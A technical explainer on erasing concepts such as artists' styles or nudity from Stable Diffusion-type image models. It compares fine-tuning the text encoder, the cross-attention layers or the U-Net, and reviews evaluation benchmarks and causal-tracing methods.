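# Choosing Which Part of a Diffusion Model to Fine-Tune When Erasing a Concept

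## The parts of a text-to-image model and the weights each choice would change

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by removing noise in small steps. These models train on enormous collections of images from the web, from which they learn, among other things, the styles of living artists, the faces of private people and pornography. Concept erasure changes some of a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, so that the model stops producing one such thing but still draws everything else as before.

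Instead of editing the weights, developers can filter the training images and train again. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was made this way and took 150,000 GPU-hours, but *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Developers can also ship a filter that blocks finished images, but anyone who has the code of an open model can switch the filter off. Editing the weights is much faster than retraining. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took about five minutes per concept. The edit is also saved in the model file, so every copy of the file includes it.

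Someone erasing a concept can edit the weights of the text encoder (the network that turns a prompt into a sequence of vectors), the cross-attention layers (where those vectors enter the image), or a larger part of the denoiser (the network that removes the noise). The example here is Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small open model from 2022 used for the experiments in both papers just named. Its denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Many newer models instead use a joint-attention transformer, which has no separate cross-attention layers, so the choice is different.

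### From the words to the picture

Software first splits a prompt, such as "a garden in the style of Van Gogh", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries. It then adds a start marker and an end marker and pads the result to 77 positions.

The text encoder converts the 77 tokens into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. It is a 12-layer transformer from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Each position uses information from the positions before it, so the vector at "Gogh" contains some information about "in the style of Van", and the vector at the end marker contains some about the whole prompt. Information about a concept is therefore also present in vectors other than those for its name. CompVis, the research group that released the model, kept the encoder frozen while training the U-Net, so the U-Net learned to use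 the vectors CLIP already produced.

The picture starts as random noise in a compressed grid called the latent, which takes less computation to process than pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) showed that a diffusion model can work in the compressed space of a separate autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images and restores them. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, which makes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

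At every step, the U-Net takes the current latent, the step number and the 77 text vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling routine removes part of that noise and passes the result back to the U-Net. After perhaps 50 steps the latent is clean, and the image decoder (the second half of the autoencoder) turns it into pixels in a single pass. The text encoder runs only once per prompt, and the U-Net uses the same vectors at every step. The image decoder never receives the prompt, and none of the three options for erasure changes its weights.

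### Where the prompt enters the image

The text vectors enter the U-Net through 16 cross-attention layers, spread over grids of several sizes. Let $x$ be the image features at one such layer, with one row per grid cell, and let $c$ be the text vectors, with one row per token. The layer computes

$$Q = xW_Q,\qquad K = cW_K,\qquad V = cW_V,\qquad \text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

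Here $d$ is the width of the queries and keys, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer does this in eight parallel heads, each with its own slice of the matrices. The key projection $W_K$ and the value projection $W_V$ act on text, while the query projection $W_Q$ acts on image features. A fourth matrix, the output projection, mixes the result before the layer adds it to the image features.

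On the finest grid, $x$ has 4,096 rows, one for each of the 64 by 64 cells, so the softmax yields a table of 4,096 by 77 weights. The column for "Gogh", reshaped to 64 by 64, is that token's attention map, which gives the token's weight at each image location. The keys help determine where and how strongly a token acts, and the values determine what it contributes there. An erasure method can target either. Attention re-steering, for instance, uses fine-tuning to push the attention maps of a concept's tokens toward zero.

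All 77 vectors pass through the same $W_K$ and $W_V$. No row or column of these matrices is used only for Van Gogh, so a change that alters his vector's key will also alter the keys of other words unless the eraser keeps them fixed. The weights in the text encoder's layers are shared in the same way. This sharing is one source of interference, the unwanted change to concepts that were meant to stay.

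The rest of the U-Net works on image features. Its self-attention layers use the same formula, except that queries, keys and values all come from $x$, so each location draws on other locations in the picture. Its convolutional layers combine each cell with its neighbours. Neither type of layer takes the text vectors as input, but the prompt still affects both indirectly, because the features that reach them already contain what earlier cross-attention layers added.

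Gandikota and colleagues compared self-attention and cross-attention using two similar pictures of a car, generated from different prompts. Self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. The example shows the mechanism, but it covers only one pair of images and one block of the U-Net, so it doesn't show how general the mechanism is. Still, it suggests why the location of an edit should matter. Changing cross-attention should produce word-bound erasure, which acts when the prompt names the concept, while changing other parts of the U-Net is more likely to produce global erasure, which acts on the visual content whatever the prompt.

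### Classifier-free guidance

At each step the U-Net in fact runs twice, once with the prompt and once without. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to make both predictions by sometimes giving it a null token in place of the condition. Stable Diffusion uses an empty prompt for this. The sampler then combines the two noise predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

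In this equation, $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $\theta$ is the weights. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes. When the guidance scale $\alpha$ is above 1, the sampler amplifies that difference. A common setting is 7.5.

Guidance magnifies an edit's effect on the prediction for a prompt, including any small trace of the concept that remains. The empty prompt also passes through the text encoder, $W_K$ and $W_V$, as a start marker, an end marker and padding. Editing any of those weights can therefore change both terms of the equation, and so every image the model generates.

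### Counting the weights

The size of each option follows from the configuration files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They give U-Net widths of 320, 640, 1280 and 1280, two layers per block, and text vectors of width 768. Three of the four shrinking blocks have two cross-attention layers each, the middle of the network has one, and three of the expanding blocks have three each. That makes 16 cross-attention layers: five of width 320, five of width 640 and six of width 1280. Their widths add up to 12,480.

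Each layer has one key matrix and one value matrix, both 768 by the layer's width. So the total is

$$2 \times 768 \times 12{,}480 = 19{,}169{,}280$$

weights. For the U-Net as a whole, ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet* gives a count of 859,520,964. That figure is for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose U-Net has the same configuration as that of 1.4. Keys and values are 2.2 percent of it.

The query and output projections add nearly 25 million more, which brings the cross-attention layers to 44 million weights, or 5.1 percent. This agrees with the 5 percent reported by Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*. They did the opposite of erasure, teaching the model new concepts from a handful of photographs. When they trained every weight in the U-Net, the cross-attention layers changed most relative to their original size. They then trained only the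 keys and values, because text enters nowhere else, and the result fitted in a 75-megabyte file, close to the 77 megabytes that 19 million weights take up at four bytes each. Much of the later interest in these matrices follows the same reasoning, but a layer that changes a lot when a model learns a new concept, such as "moongate", is not necessarily the layer that stores an existing one, such as Van Gogh.

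The text encoder has about 123 million weights. According to the dimensions in its Hugging Face configuration, 37.9 million of these are in the vocabulary table, which has a row of 768 numbers for each token, and each of the 12 transformer blocks has 7.1 million. Fine-tuning all the keys and values changes more weights than fine-tuning one of these blocks, but less than a sixth as many as fine-tuning the whole encoder.

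These proportions apply to one model family. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, has a U-Net of 2.6 billion weights and two text encoders totaling 817 million. Its text vectors are 2,048 numbers wide, and it has many more transformer layers at its coarser grids. The same arithmetic gives 70 cross-attention layers, whose keys and values hold about 341 million weights, or about 13 percent of the U-Net, so editing only the keys and values is a much bigger change in SDXL than in the earlier models.

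The key and value weights make up only 2 percent of the U-Net, but a careless change to them can damage the output for every prompt because every text vector passes through them.

### Two training objectives

An eraser also needs a training objective, and two recur throughout this literature. Below, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ for the edited model's weights. The target concept is the one to erase, and $c_{\text{tar}}$ is the text encoding of a prompt for it.

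Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It trains the edited model to match a negatively guided prediction:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{tar}}) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{\text{tar}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The term in square brackets is the same one as in the guidance equation. It is the difference that the words "Van Gogh" make to the original model's prediction. Guidance adds a multiple of this difference, whereas ESD subtracts $\eta$ times it and trains the edited model to predict the result when the prompt is "Van Gogh", so that the name steers the image away from what it used to produce.

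The formula comes from a wish about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted the edited model to generate an image $x$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c_{\text{tar}}\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

so that the more an image looks like a Van Gogh, the less often the model produces it. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c\mid x)$ in terms of $P(x\mid c)$ and $P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the fraction into a difference, and in a diffusion model the noise predictions stand in for those gradients. The expression inside the loss follows.

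Training needs only the concept's name, not images of it. At each step, the edited model generates a partly denoised latent from the prompt, the frozen copy makes its two predictions on that latent, and the optimizer moves the edited model's prediction toward their combination. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, with one latent per step. They mostly set $\eta$ to 1; higher values erase more but also interfere more with other concepts. Even with $\eta = 1$, a sampler with $\alpha = 7.5$ will push away from the original concept 7.5 times as hard as the training target does, if the edited model matches that target exactly and its prediction for the empty prompt has not changed.

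ESD leaves open what should appear in place of the concept. The concept-ablation objective of Kumari and colleagues fills that gap with an anchor concept, a broader or neutral concept that replaces the target, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" or plain "painting" for Van Gogh:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\;w_t\,\Big\|\operatorname{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{anc}})\big] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{tar}})\Big\| .$$

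Here $c_{\text{anc}}$ is the encoding of the anchor prompt and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The operator $\operatorname{sg}$, for "stop gradient", treats the anchor prediction as a constant, so the optimizer moves the target's prediction toward the anchor's rather than the reverse. For example, the model is trained to predict for "a garden in the style of Van Gogh" what it would predict for an ordinary painting of a garden.

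This objective also has a probabilistic origin. It minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the images the model makes for the anchor and for the target. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with fixed variance. The divergence between two such distributions depends only on the distance between their means, so matching noise predictions is enough. Strictly, the anchor prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues used the model being trained instead to save memory, and assumed that its behaviour on the anchor would hardly change.

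Their training set is synthetic. For an object such as Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the anchor word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. For a style, they collected painting prompts and appended "in the style of Van Gogh" and similar phrases. When a target's name contains its anchor, as "Grumpy Cat" does, the edit can also alter the anchor, so they added the ordinary diffusion loss on anchor images to prevent this. They also tried a simpler variant that pairs target prompts with anchor images and applies only the ordinary loss. It converged more slowly and did no better in most cases.

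Both losses are computed from the U-Net's output, and neither formula refers to a specific layer. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error, can reach any weight that affected that output. It reaches the text encoder's weights through the keys and values. An engineer picks a subset to train by setting the optimizer to update those weights and freezing the others.

Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned three subsets of the weights and had to choose a different learning rate for each. Before scaling by the batch size, the rates were $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for keys and values, $10^{-5}$ for token embeddings and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the full U-Net, a twentyfold range. A fair comparison of subsets therefore has to tune the learning rate for each one separately, because results from a single shared rate may reflect the rate more than which weights were trained.

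Both formulas train the model on $c_{\text{tar}}$ and similar prompts, so they also don't specify how it should handle prompts that never name the concept. What the edited model generates for "a swirling night sky over a village" depends on which component's weights the training changed.

### What papers call the options

Most papers have their own labels for the subsets, and the labels overlap. The counts below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

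| Weights that change | Number | Label in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values of cross-attention | 19 million | "Cross-Attention" (concept ablation) |
| All of cross-attention | 44 million | ESD-x |
| U-Net except cross-attention | 816 million | ESD-u |
| Whole U-Net | 860 million | "Full Weights" (concept ablation) |
| Vocabulary table of the text encoder | up to 38 million | "Embedding" (concept ablation) |
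| Whole text encoder | 123 million | text-encoder or CLIP fine-tuning |

"U-Net fine-tuning" can mean any of the first four rows, because the cross-attention layers are part of the U-Net. ESD-u leaves out the layers that ESD-x trains, so the two have no trained weights in common. The "u" stands for "unconditional", not "U-Net". "Cross-attention fine-tuning" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not include the query and output projections.

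Survey categories can also obscure which weights a method changes. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list ESD among the methods that tune the diffusion model's "backbone", although ESD-x tunes only cross-attention. They describe ESD's other version as tuning "non-attention modules", but it also tunes the self-attention layers. The same category includes SalUn, which selects influential weights anywhere in the network, and methods that add small new modules.

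Comparing the original and edited files shows every matrix that differs, so there is no need to rely on the label. An edit to the keys and values alone can change at most 32 matrices.

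## What to specify and measure before choosing a component

A request to erase a concept usually gives only its name, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity". The choice of which weights to change also depends on how far the erasure must reach, what has to survive it, who will hold the model file, how many models need the fix and what hardware is available. It is best to turn each of these into a measurement before training starts, while nobody knows which component the measurements will favour.

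### From the request to a measurement

Word-bound erasure may satisfy an artist who objects to people typing her name to get imitations of her work. A picture app for children needs global erasure, because nudity is unwelcome even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Developers can test which kind an edit achieves by generating images from prompts that name the concept and from prompts that only describe it, then counting how often the concept appears in each set.

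*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) ran this test on 79 everyday objects. MACE, a method that edits cross-attention weights, kept the object out of 98.6 percent of images when the prompt named it, but out of only 70.5 percent when the prompt gave a long description. The unedited model should be measured too, because it also missed the object in 23.2 percent of the images from long descriptions. MACE therefore drew the object 38 percent as often as the unedited model did (in 29.5 percent of images, compared with 76.8 percent). The same test is almost useless for celebrities, because unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 already failed to draw the person from a long description in 92.5 percent of images.

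The request should also list the closely related concepts that the model must still be able to generate. Someone removing Grumpy Cat probably wants to keep other cats, and perhaps other famous cats. Each of these concepts needs its own score.

On a hosted service, users can only type prompts, so tests with prompts cover most of the risk. People who download the weights can also retrain the model or put the original component back, so tests for released weights have to include both. If several models use the same text encoder, one edited encoder might work in all of them, but each model has to be tested for whether the concept is gone and whether other outputs got worse.

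Memory limits can decide the choice of component early. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) measured 16.3 GB of memory for ESD and 1.6 GB for training only the first block of the text encoder. Published timings are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues report that the unedited model took 2.5 seconds per image and ESD's edited models took 4.9 to 8.5 seconds. ESD changes weight values but adds no layers, so the extra time probably comes from the software or the machine.

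### Scoring removal and retention

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built the benchmark that many later papers use for styles and objects. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and had an online service redraw every photograph in 60 styles, which gives 24,000 stylized images. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this collection, erased one style or object at a time, and had a classifier label what the edited model drew. The benchmark has three main scores:

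- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from prompts for the target that the classifier does *not* label as the target.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of correct labels for other concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after the erasure of a style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of correct labels for concepts of the other kind, such as objects after the erasure of a style.

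Suppose an engineer erases Van Gogh's style from a model and gets these invented results:

| Prompts ask for | Images | Labelled as what the prompt asks for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh style | 20 | 3 | UA = 17/20 = 85% |
| Monet style | 20 | 12 | IRA = (12 + 19)/40 = 77.5% |
| Cartoon style | 20 | 19 | (counted in IRA) |
| Dogs | 20 | 19 | CRA = (19 + 17)/40 = 90% |
| Horses | 20 | 17 | (counted in CRA) |

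The model now gets Monet right only 60 percent of the time, even though its in-domain score of 77.5 percent looks tolerable. The real benchmark averages over 59 other styles, so losing one closely related style may barely change the score.

UA alone can't show whether fine-tuning erased the concept or damaged the whole model. A model that produces only grey noise scores 100 percent, as long as the classifier never labels the noise as the erased concept. Lee and colleagues came close to this when they trained the first block of the text encoder to turn nudity prompts into random vectors. The share of images with nudity fell from 24.8 to 0.75 percent, but the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.310 to 0.187.

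Some papers therefore report the mean of UA, IRA and CRA. But a perfect unedited model scores 0, 100 and 100, for a mean of 67 percent, so a method with a mean in the 70s is only slightly better by this measure than leaving the model unedited.

Both retention scores are necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ESD and UCE, a closed-form edit of cross-attention, each removed about 98 percent of styles. But ESD kept 81 percent of other styles and 94 percent of objects, while UCE kept 60 percent of other styles and 48 percent of objects. Narrow requests are harder. When the target was one object in one style, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, ESD removed it 91 percent of the time, but the edited model then got other objects in that style right only 5 percent of the time and the same object in other styles 15 percent of the time.

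The benchmark has clean labels, and its classifier recognizes 98 percent of the synthetic styles in generated images, compared with 57 percent for a similar classifier trained on real paintings. But the model learned the synthetic styles in a recent round of fine-tuning, so it may not store them in the same place as styles from its original training, such as Van Gogh's.

### General image quality

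For damage to everything else, most papers use captions from COCO, Microsoft's collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They generate an image for each of several thousand captions and compute two numbers. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the caption. It must come from an untouched copy of CLIP, which is easy to get wrong when the edit is in a CLIP text encoder. FID passes two sets of images through an image-recognition network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

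$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

For the second set of images, some papers use real photographs and others use the unedited model's output. One benchmark reports an FID of 15.7 for ESD on unsafe content, measured against real photographs. Lee and colleagues report 3.9 for ESD on nudity and leave the unedited model's entry blank, which suggests that they compared against that model's images. An engineer who wants to know what an edit changed should use the unedited model's output as the reference. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) does this with CMMD, an alternative to FID, and separately tests concepts from the target's domain.

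That separate test matters because losing one concept barely changes a COCO average. If 30 of 30,000 captions mention a banana, an edit that ruins every banana changes 0.1 percent of the images. FID can even improve while the model gets worse at drawing related concepts. When Wei and colleagues computed FID on their own prompts instead of COCO captions, ESD's score for objects fell from 42.9 to 34.8 (lower is better), while the share of correct images for similar objects dropped from 94.5 to 74.6 percent. For this reason, *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds a metric for related concepts, which measures, for example, whether a model can still draw a camera after guns are erased.

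### Unsafe prompts and the detectors that judge them

The standard prompts for unsafe content are I2P (inappropriate image prompts). *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) collected 4,703 of them from real users. They cover seven categories, including sexual content, self-harm and hate, and many sound harmless, so they test whether a model produces such images unasked. But most of them rarely produce nudity in any model, so a model can look safe on I2P just because of the prompts. In the dataset's own figures, only 2.8 percent of images have a nudity probability above 50 percent.

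Attack success rate (ASR) is meant to measure how often a model produces an erased concept when prompts are optimized to bring it back. Many papers also use the term for the plain detection rate on I2P, which involves no attack, so readers have to check which prompts were used. For example, *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that ESD's model reproduced the target in 26.5 percent of images from ordinary prompts and 66.7 percent from optimized ones.

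All these rates depend on a detector, usually NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Results aren't comparable when papers use different score thresholds to count an image as nude. Lee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and only four labels, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower thresholds flagged too many innocent images.

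Recent papers add a second judge, a multimodal model that takes both images and text. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9 percent of the images that an unedited FLUX.1-dev, a newer joint-attention transformer, produced from one set of attack prompts. LlavaGuard, a multimodal safety model, rated 11.5 percent of the same images unsafe. The exact gap is doubtful because Lee and colleagues report the same 67.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts from that attack, and only 25.4 percent for FLUX.

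The second judge can change a ranking. Lee and colleagues found that RECE, a closed-form method, performed as well as their own under NudeNet but worse under a multimodal judge. Multimodal judges also make mistakes. *VisualErase* (2026) reports attack success rates of 19.5 and 30.5 percent under NudeNet, and zero for both under a stricter check that also uses LlavaGuard. On a labelled set of 83 images, that check raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit images, so it may also have missed some successful attacks.

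### What the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark adds

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICCV 2025) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its 33 targets are ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content. It used 16,000 prompts per target, most of them detailed scenes written by a language model rather than short prompts such as "a photo of Pikachu".

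Moon and colleagues also measured effects that the usual scores leave out. They checked whether the edited model could still draw the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP, and whether it still drew the rest of a prompt, such as the rock and the lake in "Sonic on a rock by a lake". They translated prompts into five languages, ran an attack with optimized prompts, and recorded the computing resources used. The table covers the five fine-tuned or edited models that require little enough computation for routine use. Its figures are averages over all four categories, except in the last column, which leaves out unsafe content because they didn't run that test on it.

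| Model | Target appears | Target appears under attack | Related words drawn correctly | Rest of prompt present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.9% | 49.1% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Concept ablation | 30.1% | 28.0% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 14.8% | 26.0% | 54.8% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 25.2% | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 10.7% | 31.6% | 49.7% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 56.6% |

No method was best on every measure. Receler, which adds a small trained module, removed the most but also preserved the least of the rest of the prompt. UCE had the best average rank across all the tasks but barely reduced unsafe content, from 64.7 percent for the unedited model to 60.3 percent. Someone who needed to remove nudity and chose by average rank would have picked the worst of the seven methods for that task.

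The damage also reached concepts that few people would list as related. Erasing Pikachu cut the share of correct banana images from 80 percent to 20 percent with ESD and 10 percent with Receler, presumably because bananas are yellow too. These figures are rough, since each word had ten images. FID on COCO barely reflected such losses. For the ten characters, MACE's FID was 12.99, slightly better than the original model's 13.20, while its score on related words fell from 57.8 to 38.3 percent.

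The attack was weak outside unsafe content. On average, its optimized prompts produced the target in the unedited model less often than ordinary prompts did, so low numbers in that column are poor evidence of resistance. The attack was stronger for unsafe content, where ESD's rate rose from 34.3 to 47.6 percent.

### A minimum test sheet

These benchmarks compare published methods that differ in objective, training data and weights at once. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) puts twelve techniques and nine metrics into one shared pipeline, but each technique keeps its own settings by default. An engineer has to hold everything else constant to learn the effect of the choice of component.

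The images that training tries to preserve are easy to overlook. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) erased "football field" twice with the same method but different preserved images. The CLIP score for indoor basketball courts fell by 0.1 points when the preserved images showed only sports scenes and by 15.5 points when they showed no sports, on a scale where a typical image scores about 30. This was one concept and one method, but the effect is large enough to hide a difference between components.

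Benitez Pereira and colleagues also recommend matching removal strength before comparing damage, since a weaker edit does less harm. They tried to match it by tuning settings by hand but didn't fully succeed. Saving the model at regular steps is easier, because the engineer can then compare components both at the same step and at the same level of removal. Seeds also need checking, because a software error gave two of their three tasks different seeds before and after the edit, which added noise to the comparisons.

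Sample size limits the precision of all these measurements. A share $p$ measured on $n$ independent images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a share of 10 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points either way with 100 images and 2.6 points with 500. The quantities below are based on this calculation and are a working minimum, not a published standard.

| Item | Minimum for every component |
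|---|---|
| Objective | One loss, with the same anchor, training prompts and preserved images |
| Training | The same steps and batch size, with models saved at the same intervals; a separately tuned learning rate, with equal numbers of trials |
| Repeats | Three training runs with different seeds |
| Baseline | The unedited model, on the same prompts and image seeds |
| Removal | 500 images from prompts that name the target and 500 from descriptions |
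| Relatives | At least five, with 100 images and a separate score for each |
| Other content | Unrelated concepts, plus CLIP score and FID on COCO captions, with the unedited model's images as the reference |
| Recovery | Prompts optimized afresh against each edited model, with equal computing time |
| Judging | A detector with stated labels and threshold, a multimodal judge, and 100 images checked by hand |
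| Cost | Peak memory, training time and file size on one machine |

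## Tracing which layers carry a concept

Running every test on every component takes many training runs. An engineer could skip most of them by first finding out which layers carry the concept, then editing only those. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried this on Stable Diffusion by adapting causal tracing, a technique other researchers had used to look for facts inside language models.

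### How causal tracing works

Tracing a concept such as Van Gogh's style takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model draws "a house in the style of Van Gogh" as usual, and the software records the activations (outputs) of every layer at every denoising step.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the word embeddings for "Van Gogh" before the text encoder processes them. The image loses the style.
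3. In the restored run, the software repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one layer's activations with those from the clean run. If the style comes back, that layer counts as a causal state.

Basu and colleagues repeated the third run for each of 70 layers in the U-Net: self-attention, cross-attention, convolutional blocks, and feed-forward layers, which process each location separately. They also tested 24 layers in the text encoder, two in each of its 12 blocks, restoring one token position at a time.

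They scored each layer by how much restoring it improved the match between the image and the prompt $p$:

$$\text{effect of layer } i = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_i^{\text{restored}}, p) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, p)\,\big| .$$

The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so they used only the first term. To set a cutoff, they asked people whether the restored images matched the captions, using ten prompts for each attribute. The cutoff was the lowest average score among the layers whose images matched for all ten prompts. The label "causal" therefore depends on a small set of human judgements and on how well CLIP recognizes the attribute.

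### Many places in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

The 1,344 captions covered objects, styles, colours and actions. Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, with more in the expanding half, and they differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer was causal only for style. One causal layer for objects was a convolutional block in the shrinking half, and one for colour was a feed-forward layer nearby. Basu and colleagues concluded that the cross-attention layers were not causally important, but in their results the one in the middle of the U-Net was causal for actions.

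The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer was causal, and only at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". Restoring a later layer didn't bring the concept back. The same single state was causal in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

### Diff-QuickFix: editing the layer that tracing found

If a single layer is causal, a very small edit may be enough. Diff-QuickFix, the method that Basu and colleagues built on this finding, changes only that layer's output projection, the matrix applied after attention has mixed the tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this matrix has 768 by 768 entries, or about 590,000 weights, half a percent of the text encoder.

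The edit is a closed-form one, which means that solving an equation gives the new weights without any gradient training. Suppose the target concept is R2D2 and the anchor concept is "robot". Let $k_i$ be the vector at the last subject token just before the output projection, for the $i$-th prompt about R2D2. Let $v_i$ be what the original projection $W'$ outputs for the matching prompt about a robot. The new matrix $W$ should turn each $k_i$ into $v_i$ but stay close to $W'$:

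$$\min_W\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wk_i - v_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|W-W'\|_2^2 .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term holds the matrix in place. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$W\Big(\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big) = \sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}+\lambda W',$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the answer:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

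The inverse always exists when $\lambda$ is positive. No images appear in the equation, so the method needs only pairs of prompts.

With a single pair of prompts, the solution simplifies to

$$W = W' + \frac{(v-W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+\|k\|^2}.$$

This form shows how the edit interferes with other words. The output for a word with vector $u$ moves by $(v-W'k)$ times $k^{\top}u/(\lambda+\|k\|^2)$. The output doesn't change if the word's vector is perpendicular to R2D2's, and it moves almost as far as R2D2's output does if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

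Basu and colleagues report that the edit takes less than a second, 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning the U-Net. They measured erasure by the CLIP score between the new images and the name of the erased concept, where lower is better. Their scores were comparable to those of ESD and concept ablation. When they erased 50 artists' styles at once, the average score fell from 0.29 to 0.21. They also checked whether single edits damaged other concepts, and erasing one of ten concepts left the scores of the other nine essentially unchanged.

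They also tested the location by applying the same equation to the self-attention layers in the encoder's other 11 blocks, but the model still drew the concept. Within this encoder, tracing had identified the layer where the edit worked.

Some prompts still produced the concept after the edit. After the removal of Van Gogh, the misspelling "van gog" no longer produced his style, but the prompt "Starry night painting" still did. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. Basu and colleagues expected such failures because Diff-QuickFix doesn't change the U-Net, which can still generate everything it could before. They tested the method on styles, objects and facts, but not on nudity, where it does much worse.

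### Newer models lack the single causal state

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on more models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). They did not find the single causal state in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, an open model whose encoder is the language model T5. Only about 5 percent of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and none stood out in DeepFloyd's. They concluded that the single state appears only when CLIP is a model's only text encoder.

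That is a broad rule to base on a few models, but it has plausible explanations. SDXL has two text encoders, so restoring a layer in one leaves the other's output corrupted. In T5, each token draws on the tokens before and after it, so information about "Van Gogh" may be spread over many vectors instead of collecting at "Gogh".

Their alternative, LocoGen, changes the prompt given to a few consecutive cross-attention layers, without corrupting or restoring anything. Those layers get a neutral prompt, such as "a painting", while the rest get the original, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. Testing only consecutive layers keeps the search short, since SDXL has 66 sets of five consecutive layers, compared with 12.1 million sets of any five.

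| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers that control style | Layers that control objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8–9 | 6–7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8–10 | 8–10 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45–47 | 15–19 |
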